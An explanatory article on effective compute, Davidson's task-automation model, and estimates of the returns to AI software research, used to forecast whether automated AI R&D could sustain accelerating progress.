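# How automating AI software research speeds up the growth of effective compute, and when the feedback stalls

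## Effective compute and the loop from automation to faster progress

AI software research is the search for better ways to build, train and run AI systems. People used to do almost all of it, but AI systems now do part of it, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that AI companies already report faster internal research as a result. This research produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. Economists and AI forecasters want to know how much this feedback loop speeds up progress, and whether it could continue without more people or more chips. Most of them work with a quantity called effective compute.

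"Compute" is the field's word for the calculation that computer chips carry out. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point. Physical compute (H) is the amount of calculation that the available chips can do, whatever software runs on them. The software level (A) is the factor by which current algorithms multiply the value of that calculation, relative to some base year. Effective compute is the product:

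effective compute = H × A

Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips while its software becomes three times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 2 × 3 = 6 times what it was, so it can train a model that would have taken six times its original stock of chips with the old software.

To measure A, researchers hold a result fixed and track how much compute it takes to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the rule that if each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, effective compute doubles every 12 months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5× a year.

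### Three components whose growth rates add

Physical compute itself depends on how much money a developer spends and on how much calculation a dollar buys. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore writes the effective compute in the largest training run as a product of three things:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

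The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, provided that "growth rate" means the continuous rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm. Something that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. The table combines three plausible figures. A November 2026 data insight from the research group Epoch AI, listed under its *Our latest work*, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 3× a year (and Anthropic's at 4×). For hardware, Davidson cites an earlier forecast that FLOP per dollar will double every 2.5 years. The 3× for software is a mid-range estimate.

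| Component | Factor per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.00 | 1.099 |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.32 | 0.277 |
| Software | 3.00 | 1.099 |
| Effective compute | 11.88 | 2.475 |

This is an illustration, since OpenAI's spending covers all its compute and not just one training run. The same arithmetic can show how much of the growth in effective compute comes from software and how much from added compute. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland puts software progress at about 6.3× a year and growth in compute at 4.5×, and attributes 55% of the total to software. The 55% comes from the logarithms: ln 6.3 is 1.84, ln 4.5 is 1.50, and 1.84 is 55% of their sum.

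Software is by far the least certain of the three components. Invoices record spending and chips have published specifications, but the software level has to be estimated by statistically comparing models whose training compute outsiders often have to guess. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better pre-training algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 2.7× a year (about 1.8× to 6.3×). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models within three families and gets anything from 1× to 50×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho settles on 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and adds that his guess might change from day to day. Across Ho's interval, software's share of the growth in effective compute in the table ranges from a third to three quarters.

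### What counts as software

In this literature, software progress covers anything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. It includes new algorithms, such as the switch from the LSTM, an older network design for text, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. It also includes better data, which developers get by filtering web text, choosing the mixture of sources, and generating synthetic examples with other models. Ho describes an early case of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs: DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Post-training, the further training that teaches a raw text predictor to follow instructions or reason before answering, also counts, though Ho warns that existing estimates mostly fail to capture it. Software progress also includes better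 tooling, such as the low-level programs (kernels) that keep chips busy, but gains from tooling can have a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that kernels running at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

The same idea applies to running a finished model, which matters a lot once models do research. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year. Some of that fall comes from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware. Excluding both, efficiency has improved about 3× a year.

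Treating algorithmic progress as one multiplier is convenient but somewhat wrong. Algorithms in the narrow sense seem to explain less of it than the name suggests. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that they contribute about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. Ho suspects that most of the gains come from data, on which leading companies spend billions of dollars. If so, some of the gains that appear to come from research come from data that developers bought, and Davidson's framework does not account for data separately.

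The size of the multiplier also depends on how much compute it multiplies. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), as Ho reports them, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer who adds chips therefore gets a larger multiplier without inventing anything new. This complicates any argument about what software could do with a fixed stock of chips, although the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below commercial training runs.

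### Tasks and their weights

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses the cognitive task as the unit of work for describing how far AI has taken over research. A cognitive task is any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. Manual jobs include cognitive tasks too. A plumber performs them when looking at a leak, listening to the pipes, picking a plan and deciding on each hand movement. Davidson means the lowest-level tasks, each small enough that an AI system either does it or doesn't.

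Some tasks matter more than others, so each one gets a weight equal to its share of earnings in a base year, which for Davidson is 2020:

weight of task T = money people earn while doing T ÷ money people earn on all tasks

Each person's contribution is the time spent on T multiplied by hourly pay. Suppose a research group has a payroll of $10 million, with $4 million going to writing and fixing code, $3 million to setting up and watching experiments, $2 million to interpreting results and $1 million to deciding what to try next. If AI takes over all the coding, the automated share (f) is 40%. The share would still be 40% if code made up nine tenths of everything the group wrote down.

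The base year has to stay fixed because automation changes the prices. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that when tasks complement one another, the ones that machines do become cheap and their share of spending shrinks. With current-year weights, f could therefore fall even though no task had gone back to people. But fixed weights have no weight for the new tasks that research keeps producing after the base year, and Davidson concedes that the share is hard to measure in practice.

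Automating a task requires both an AI system that can perform it and enough compute to run many copies of that system. If AI could perform half of all tasks but the available chips could run only one copy, nearly all the people doing those tasks would carry on as before. In Davidson's example, to automate the writing of emails, AI must produce more emails a day than people do now, of similar quality.

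### The loop

The feedback runs through four steps.

1. AI systems take over more research tasks, so f rises.
2. Research input (I), the total quality-adjusted effort going into software research in a year, rises as well. People can concentrate on the tasks that remain, and AI can do its own tasks in larger volume than people ever did.
3. With more research input, the software level A climbs faster. By how much depends on the returns to research.
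4. Effective compute, H × A, goes up even if nobody buys a single new chip.

Step 4 then feeds back in two places. A developer with more effective compute can train more capable models, which can take on further tasks, and this leads back to step 1. It can also run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, which leads back to step 2. If s is the share of physical compute that runs AI systems doing software research, then AI research labour (C) is

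C = s × H × A

Suppose a company sets aside 10% of its chips for automated AI research, enough to run 10,000 copies of a model. If better software makes the model twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run 20,000 copies. Tadepalli calls this an efficiency gain, as distinct from a capability gain, which lets a model do new tasks, and argues that neither can replace the other. More copies help little with tasks that only people can do, and new abilities without more copies spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more tasks.

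An elasticity measures the strength of a link in this chain. It is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.4.

Cunningham and colleagues describe other loops, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for chips and data. Models of the software loop still usually hold physical compute and the number of human researchers constant. Tadepalli's reason is that the chip supply is unlikely to respond within the short periods at issue. Holding these inputs constant also separates the effect of the feedback from growth that a larger budget would have produced anyway.

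### Level, growth rate and acceleration

"AI speeds up AI research" can mean at least three things, and people often confuse them. The table shows a software level that starts at 1 and triples every year, followed by three variations on it.

| Case | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| One-time doubling, then triples every year | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 | 162 |
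| Quadruples every year | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Grows 3×, then 4×, 5× and 6× | 1 | 3 | 12 | 60 | 360 |

The one-time doubling raises the level of effective compute, putting the developer about seven and a half months ahead of the original path, and that lead never grows. Quadrupling is a higher growth rate, so the lead widens every year. In the last row the growth rate rises, which is acceleration. That row stays behind the quadrupling row for three years, so someone comparing only levels during that time would wrongly pick quadrupling as the more dramatic case.

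Aghion and colleagues show how automation can produce each of these outcomes. In their model, people and machines together produce new ideas, tasks complement one another, and ideas may get harder to find. If the automated share of tasks rises once and then stays constant, research speeds up temporarily, but growth eventually returns to its old rate and the only lasting gain is a higher level. If automation takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth settles at a permanently higher rate, because a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines do every research task and capital keeps accumulating, growth can accelerate without limit.

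Davidson gives the same caution about his own figures. He writes that automating half of research tasks all at once would more than double a year's research output, but that faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the yearly rate then slows.

Self-sustaining acceleration is the strict form of the last case, in which growth keeps speeding up through the feedback alone, with human labour and physical compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three regimes. As software improves, the growth rate falls if the feedback is weaker than a certain threshold, stays constant if it is exactly at the threshold, and rises if it is stronger. AI contributes to its own improvement in all three, so showing that it does so does not settle which one applies. A burst of acceleration does not settle it either, because AI may improve one component of training very quickly, and this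 "growth spurt", as they call it, ends once the components AI cannot improve dominate the cost.

### Where the idea came from

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good did not ask how much harder each further improvement would be, or what else the work would need. Cunningham and colleagues single out this step in his argument, noting that full automation need not bring an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

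In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones supplied much of the missing economics by adding automation to the equation for producing new ideas. Their machines, though, are ordinary capital, which a society accumulates by saving. In the basic model, better software doesn't make a given machine do more research.

Davidson's 2023 report added that link in an early formal model of AI progress built around compute. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines the task-based economics of Aghion, Jones and Jones with Ajeya Cotra's method for estimating how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system. In each time step of the simulation, the effective compute in the largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training would take 10^32 FLOP for AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36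 FLOP for it to do all of them. Automation then raises research input, research improves software and hardware, and the next step begins with more effective compute. The model also includes the growth of the whole economy and rising investment in chips. The 2026 papers by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues mostly leave those out and focus on what the software loop could do without them.

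## How automating tasks increases research input

How far research input (I) rises when AI takes over part of the work depends on how the output of different tasks combines. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson describes a gradual transition between two extremes. At first people do every task, so research input equals human research labour (I = L). At the end AI does every task, so research input equals AI research labour (I = C). Calculating research input between these extremes requires a rule for combining the work of people and AI on different tasks.

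### Combining human and AI effort

Davidson models research as many separate tasks and multiplies the effort on each to get total input, a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas. Neglecting one task greatly reduces total input, and zero effort on any task makes it zero, so it is better to spread effort evenly.

Suppose people divide their time evenly among the tasks they still do, and AI labour covers the automated tasks just as evenly. If all tasks carry the same weight, effort comes to L/(1 − f) on each human task and C/f on each automated one. Research input is then

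I = (L/(1 − f))^(1−f) × (C/f)^f

Davidson uses a shorter version:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

He leaves out a factor that he calls an unimportant constant. The factor does vary with f, but only between 1 and 2, and it peaks when AI does half of the tasks.

L and C must be in the same unit. The natural one is the researcher, so C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, divided by the amount needed to match one human researcher.

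Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to 100,000 researchers, and AI does half of the tasks. The 1,000 people work on only half the tasks, so each of those tasks gets as much attention as it would from a staff of 2,000 covering every task. Likewise, each automated task gets as much attention as it would from a staff of 200,000. Research input is the square root of 2,000 × 200,000, or 20,000. The company does research as if it employed 20,000 people and no AI, an uplift of 20. Adding the two workforces together would give 101,000, which is far too high because the extra AI labour can't help with the human half of the tasks.

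Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's model splits this kind of gain into two parts. In its example, AI automates half the tasks. The first part comes from people moving to the other half and doubling their effort on each task. If AI at least keeps pace on its own half, this doubles total input. Under the same condition, automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies input by at least 1/(1 − f), which is 1.25 for 20% of tasks and 4 for 75%. The second part comes from AI doing more work on each of its tasks than people did. In the example, AI puts in 100 times the human effort per task, which multiplies input by another 100^0.5, or 10.

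The exponents in the formula measure task importance, which is the percentage by which research input rises when output on a task or group of tasks rises by 1%. When f is one half, 1% more AI labour raises research input by 0.5%, whether AI does ten times or a million times as much as people used to do. The Cobb-Douglas form simplifies by keeping each task's importance constant. The simulation in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses a more general function, in which automated tasks can become less important as AI output grows.

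### Three sources of growth

Over time L, C and f can all change. Taking the logarithm of the full formula and differentiating it gives the growth rate of research input as a sum of three terms:

growth of I = (1 − f) × growth of L
 + f × growth of C
 + (rise in f per year) × ln(AI effort per automated task ÷ human effort per human task)

The growth rate of research input includes a weighted average of growth in human labour on the tasks people still do and growth in AI labour on the tasks AI does. The last line is the switching term, which covers the tasks that pass from people to AI during the year. Davidson's growth formula includes only the weighted average, but the switching term follows from his model once f can change.

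The logarithm in the switching term comes from the tasks that move to AI, where effort jumps from the human level to the AI level. When a small batch of tasks moves while L and C stay the same, people can put more effort into each of their remaining tasks, and AI has to put less into each task it was already doing. These two effects cancel exactly, leaving only the change on the tasks that moved.

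Ignoring switching for now, this example assumes that human research labour grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year and AI research labour at 65%. The 20% figure is the rate in Davidson's simulation before investors respond to AI's economic potential, while the 65% figure is only illustrative.

| Automated share (f) | From human labour | From AI labour | Growth of research input | Doubling time |
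|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 0.25 | 15% | 16% | 31% | 2.2 years |
| 0.5 | 10% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 0% | 65% | 65% | 1.1 years |

Every extra percentage point of automation adds 0.45 points to the growth rate, one hundredth of the gap between 65 and 20. The gap matters as much as f does, because if AI labour and human labour grew at the same rate, raising f would not change the growth rate of research input. If companies hired people faster than they added AI labour, raising f would lower it. The example also treats the growth of C as given, although better software partly drives that growth.

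Cunningham and colleagues reach nearly the same weighted average another way. They measure the growth of research effort as the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Their inputs are human researchers, the compute that runs AI researchers, and the compute for experiments. Davidson's simple formula doesn't include experiment compute. The two approaches agree because, in a Cobb-Douglas model, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget in proportion to the exponents. With f at 25%, it would spend one dollar on running AI researchers for every three dollars on salaries.

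Company accounts could therefore give a rough estimate of f, but outsiders can't see them. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what AI companies spend on running models for research. Another way to measure research effort is to adjust total research spending for changes in input prices, but they know of no existing price index that fits, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

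### Why switching a task gives a one-time gain

Suppose f rises from 25% to 30% within a year, and AI puts 20 times as much effort into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs. The switching term is 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15. Research input grows by about 47% that year, compared with 31% the year before. If f then stays at 30%, growth falls to 33.5%.

Most of the speed-up disappears because each task can be automated only once. The jump in effort on the newly automated tasks permanently raises the level of research input, but it adds nothing to growth in later years. The remaining 2.25 points last as long as AI labour keeps growing faster than human labour. They come from the weighted average, in which 5% of research now grows with the amount of AI instead of the number of people.

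If AI only matches human effort per task, the switching term adds nothing, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The doubling in Open Philanthropy's half-automated example still happens, but as growth in C, because AI labour has to expand to cover each further task as thoroughly as people cover theirs.

A high automated share f doesn't by itself mean fast growth, because growth also depends on how fast f rises. By the rule of 1/(1 − f), automating 90% of tasks should multiply output per person at least tenfold. A tenfold gain is less than 1% a year over 300 years, but 23% a year over ten. The slow pace of past automation therefore answers an objection to the model that Davidson considers in the *Takeoff speeds report*, that machines have already taken over most of the work people did centuries ago and economic growth never exploded.

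### What it takes to automate a task

Automating a task requires AI that can perform it and enough compute to run that AI. Davidson counts AI as capable only if it can "readily" perform the task, meaning that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. An AI system that could do the task only after people had rebuilt the whole workflow around it doesn't qualify.

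In Davidson's simulation, AI reaches this standard for more tasks as training runs grow, from 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP of effective compute to all of them at 10^36. He sets the percentages for other amounts of compute with a method he calls "pretty hacky". Each tenfold increase in training compute unlocks more tasks than the one before, and going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many tenfold increases as going from 20% to 100%. That puts the first 1% at about 10^30 FLOP. Research tasks need somewhat less training compute than the rest of the economy, according to the Open Philanthropy summary, so AI that can do 20% of all economic tasks might already do 40% of those in research and development.

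*GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, also makes the automatable share of tasks depend on effective compute, but it uses a simpler curve. The curve is made of segments, and within each segment every tenfold increase in compute adds the same share of tasks. Neither model's curve is based on observations of which tasks AI took over at which level of compute. The choice of curve matters a good deal because it determines how quickly f rises, and therefore how large the switching term gets.

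The running-cost condition depends on how many people do the task now, how much compute is available for AI researchers, how much of it an AI system needs to match one person, and what other advantages AI has. Davidson guesses that, with 2020 algorithms, matching a person takes 10^15 FLOP per second on the tasks at the 20% mark and 10^17 on the most demanding ones. He also assumes AI is 60 times as productive in research because it thinks faster (10×), doesn't need sleep or leisure (3×), and has better motivation and coordination (2×). He presents all these figures as rough guesses.

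In his simulations, the compute needed to run AI systems is rarely the constraint. In one of his examples, a developer spends four months and the equivalent of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms on training an AI system that can do all research tasks. If running a copy takes 10^16 FLOP per second, a tenth of the compute used for training could run 100 million copies. That is far more than the number of AI researchers, so a developer that can train such a system can also run enough copies to replace them.

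This conclusion depends on training requiring an enormous amount of compute. If AI could learn to do research with far less, the ability would come early and the chips to run it might be scarce. Davidson accepts this exception. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it possible, and list the compute for running AI researchers among the potential bottlenecks, since better models help less if a company can't run enough of them. Without data on AI companies' spending, outsiders can't tell whether AI's ability or the compute to run it limits these companies more today.

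The conditions also interact. *GATE* counts inference scaling (giving a finished model more compute to work on a problem) as part of the model's ability. When Davidson tried a similar variant, in which plentiful compute for running a model makes up for too little training, software research became fully automated much earlier.

Replacing people also gets harder as automation proceeds. If AI takes over email and the staff spend the freed hours on coding, replacing them at coding takes more AI labour than it would have before. Even where both conditions hold, regulation, reluctant staff or the effort of changing a routine may keep people on a task. Davidson leaves out such delays, so his f is closer to what AI could take over than to what it has taken over.

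### When automation starts to outweigh hiring

Davidson uses the growth formula to estimate when AI starts to matter more for software progress than added investment in human researchers. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that once investors recognize AI's potential, human input to software research grows 25% a year, while effective compute grows about 100% a year. AI's contribution is f × 100%, which overtakes 25% when AI does a quarter of the tasks. The same calculation gives thresholds of 25% of tasks for chip research and 45% for chip spending.

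AI's contribution rises linearly with f, so at 10% automation it already adds 10 percentage points of growth a year. Above 25%, AI contributes more growth than hiring does, but nothing else about the loop changes at that point. Whether the feedback could continue without any hiring is a separate question.

The estimate also depends on how each contribution is counted. Davidson compares AI's contribution with the full 25% growth from human input, but by his own formula that growth counts only on the tasks people still do. With that correction, AI's contribution exceeds the human one once 20% of tasks are automated. Adding the switching term lowers this threshold further. If f rises five points a year and AI puts ten times the human effort into each task, switching adds another 11.5 points of growth and the threshold falls to about 11%.

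Davidson warns that allowing for bottlenecks would, by contrast, raise the 25% figure, because it comes from the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which AI's growing output never loses importance. In a note, he suggests that something like 35% is more realistic.

Davidson's growth rates date from 2023, and both have turned out too low for the leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff there grew two- to threefold a year and that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. Combined with the threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models, this chip growth would make AI research labour grow at a continuous rate of about 229% a year if the share of chips devoted to it stayed constant. The continuous rate for staff is 69% to 110%. Davidson's method then gives a threshold of 30% to 48%, or 23% to 32% after the correction for the tasks that people no longer do. This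 is only a rough update, because total staff includes people who aren't researchers and the chip figure isn't specific to these companies. The threshold hasn't fallen even though compute has grown much faster than Davidson assumed, because hiring has also sped up.

### How well the assumptions hold

Cunningham and colleagues think the form of the function that combines people and AI isn't obvious. It depends on how much research benefits from extra intelligence and on how AI systems differ from people, both of which they consider poorly understood. The Cobb-Douglas form is a convenient guess, and its more specific assumptions raise further problems.

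One assumption is that tasks are separate, so AI can take over any of them without affecting the others. Davidson points out that automating a task often standardises the work around it, which makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. He expects that a model with this effect would produce fewer very sudden or very slow transitions. But tasks can also be hard to separate. In a note to the Open Philanthropy summary, he cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations contain some tasks suited to machine learning, few consist entirely of them, and using the technology usually means redesigning the job. Davidson infers that AI may need to be almost as capable to automate part of a job as to automate all of it. If so, f would stay low for a long time and then rise abruptly, and switching would contribute a lot, but only briefly.

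The fixed list of tasks leaves out new ones, such as writing instructions for AI systems and checking their results, which took up hardly anyone's time in 2020. Davidson replies in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a new human task is a new use of an old one, which makes the old task more important. His full simulation can represent this change, but the Cobb-Douglas version keeps each task's importance fixed, so it probably overstates the gain if new tasks fall mostly to people. AI can also make new kinds of work possible, which Davidson would represent as extra output on tasks AI already does. He concedes that a fixed list is misleading and may cause other problems.

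The base-year weights pose a subtler problem, because pay matches a task's importance only if research groups allocate their people efficiently. Davidson suggests that a sceptic could treat f as an arbitrary scale of AI ability, but a threshold of 25% would then have no clear meaning, because f is an exponent in the formula.

Wrong weights can change the estimated level of research input much more than its growth rate. In the research group from the previous section, coding accounted for 40% of pay and deciding what to try next for 10%. If the true weight of those decisions is 30%, and the other weights shrink in proportion, AI that takes over all the coding has an f of 31%, not 40%. With human labour growing 20% a year and AI labour 65%, research input then grows 34% a year instead of 38%. With 1,000 researchers and AI labour worth 100,000, the level of research input falls from about 12,400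 to 7,800.

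## How much software progress extra research buys

More research input raises the software level, but each further gain takes more input as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Models of the loop describe this with the returns to research (r), the number of times the software level doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative research input (Q) is the total research input over all years so far.

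### The growth law

In its simplest form, the law makes the software level a power of cumulative research input:

A = constant × Q^r

Taking logarithms and differentiating turns this into a statement about growth rates:

growth of A = r × growth of Q

Doubling accumulated research, Q, multiplies the software level by 2^1.2, or 2.3, if r is 1.2, and by 1.7 if r is 0.8. If a field has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of work and employs 2,000 people, Q grows by 20% this year, and with an r of 1.2 the software level rises by 24%. If the field still employs 2,000 people next year, Q grows by 16.7% and the software level by 20%. With a constant staff, the software level's percentage growth rate falls each year, whatever the value of r.

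Most papers start from the amount of software progress at each moment, following a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Apart from a constant that sets the units, the equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × I^λ

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A = I^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. When more people work at the same time, some of them try the same ideas or wait for one another's results. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of the research group Forethought, use a λ of 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). At this value, doubling the number of people working in parallel speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

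The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a β of 0.5, the same research input produces 29% slower growth once the software level has doubled. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

Software grows at a constant rate only if I^λ rises as fast as A^β. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as yearly research input, so r = λ/β, and each doubling of the software level takes 1/r doublings of yearly input. To keep up its pace after software has doubled, a field needs 1.8 times as much yearly input if r is 1.2, and 2.4 times as much if r is 0.8.

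The two forms of the law match exactly if λ is 1. If λ is lower, the timing of the work matters too. A thousand people working for two years and two thousand working for one year add the same amount to Q, but with a λ of 0.6 the smaller group does about 32% more useful work because its members duplicate less of each other's work. The simple form is still accurate when research input grows steadily, as most estimates of r assume.

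Data constrain the ratio r = λ/β much more tightly than they constrain λ or β separately. According to Tadepalli, this is because the software level has no natural unit, so rescaling it changes β without changing anything observable. *GATE* therefore assumes a λ of 0.4, takes an r of 1.25 from earlier research, and calculates β as 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32.

### Why faster growth in research takes years to show up

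Yearly input and cumulative input can grow at very different rates, because Q includes all the work of earlier years. Its growth rate is this year's input divided by the accumulated total:

growth of Q = I ÷ Q

If yearly input has grown at 20% a year for a long time, Q equals five years of research at the current level and also grows at 20%. In the earlier example, where AI does half of research tasks, yearly input grows at 42.5%, leaving aside the one-time gain from switching. Q was built up under slower growth, so its growth rate takes years to catch up. The table compares this case with a one-time doubling of yearly input, after which input grows at 20% again.

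| Years after the change | Growth of Q if input growth rises from 20% to 42.5% | Growth of Q if input doubles once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 32% | 28% |
| 5 | 37% | 25% |
| 10 | 42% | 21% |

With an r of 1.2, software growth in the first case, where input grows permanently faster, rises from 24% to 29% after one year and 45% after five, and eventually approaches 51%. Half of the increase happens in the first 2.7 years. A one-time doubling of input raises software growth immediately, but the effect then fades. For the first two years, its effect is larger than that of permanently faster input growth.

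Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation for how the growth rate adjusts. In the notation used here, it is

yearly change in the logarithm of A's growth rate = λ × growth of I − β × growth of A

The right side is zero when software grows r times as fast as research input. Until then the growth rate keeps changing, and it changes more slowly when λ is small. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, r is still 1.2, but half the increase in the example takes 4.5 years instead of 2.7. Two models with the same r can therefore give different results for the first few years of automation.

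The delay also affects how researchers estimate r. The easiest method is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input, but Cunningham and colleagues note that this gives exactly r only if software growth is constant. Staff numbers at AI companies began to grow much faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If software growth has not caught up, this method underestimates r. The method can also overestimate r. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, warns that it probably does so by a substantial amount in computer chess.

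### How fast software has improved

The top half of that division, the growth of software, has no agreed value. Three figures appear most often, and they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the lowest estimate, usually rounded to 3× a year. It compares 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

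Cunningham and colleagues also cite two figures that cover the whole process of making a model. Parker Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 estimate is 3.5× a year, and Anson Ho's judgement is 10×.

Other measurements widen the range. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, or about 6.3× a year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The figure of about 3× in *The Price of Progress* comes from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and has a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

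The lowest estimate is one Tadepalli draws from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Of a total gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, changes that help more at larger scale account for 2,700×. The remaining factor of 2.6 over those eleven years does not depend on the amount of compute.

The next table divides each of these growth rates by 0.86, Tadepalli's central figure for the continuous yearly growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. At that rate, staff numbers multiply by 2.4 each year.

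| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Growth rate | Growth rate ÷ 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gains independent of scale | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a finished model | 3.2 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
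| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training for a given capability | 6.3 | 1.85 | 2.1 |
| Ho | Whole process, by judgement | 10 | 2.30 | 2.7 |

The last column is only a rough guide to r, because the staff growth figures cover the years after 2022 and some of the software figures cover earlier periods. Changing only the software measure moves the estimate from far below 1 to well above 2. That range includes 1, the threshold above which progress would speed up and below which it would slow down if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back.

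### Estimates of the returns to research

Davidson's 2023 model used an r of 1.25, with a range of 0.8 to 5, based on progress in image recognition. The following year, *Estimating Idea Production* compared several ways of estimating r and applied them to five kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, a chess program, and gave an r of 0.83. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports a standard error of 0.15 for this estimate.

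Estimates for the other four kinds are higher and much less certain. Their medians are all above 1, but the 90% intervals for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and linear programming (a standard optimisation method) include values below 1. Only the interval for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true, is entirely above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* cautions that the results depend on the prior, the range of values considered likely before seeing the data. This makes a 90% interval entirely above 1 weaker evidence than it appears.

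Even the chess result does not establish that research input causes progress. The link between the two is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but people may join a field because it is progressing. The study could not correct for this and describes its evidence as weak.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI, the highest being for language models. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the unique authors who had published in each field. Tadepalli's own 2026 estimate uses the efficiency of running models, since this determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can supply. He combines four measurements of software efficiency into a growth rate of 0.92 and divides it by the staff growth of 0.86, which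 gives 1.07.

| Estimate | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Image recognition | 1.25 | 0.8 to 5 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer vision | above 1 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | SAT solvers | above 1 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
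| *Estimating Idea Production* | Linear programming | above 1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running costs and training efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

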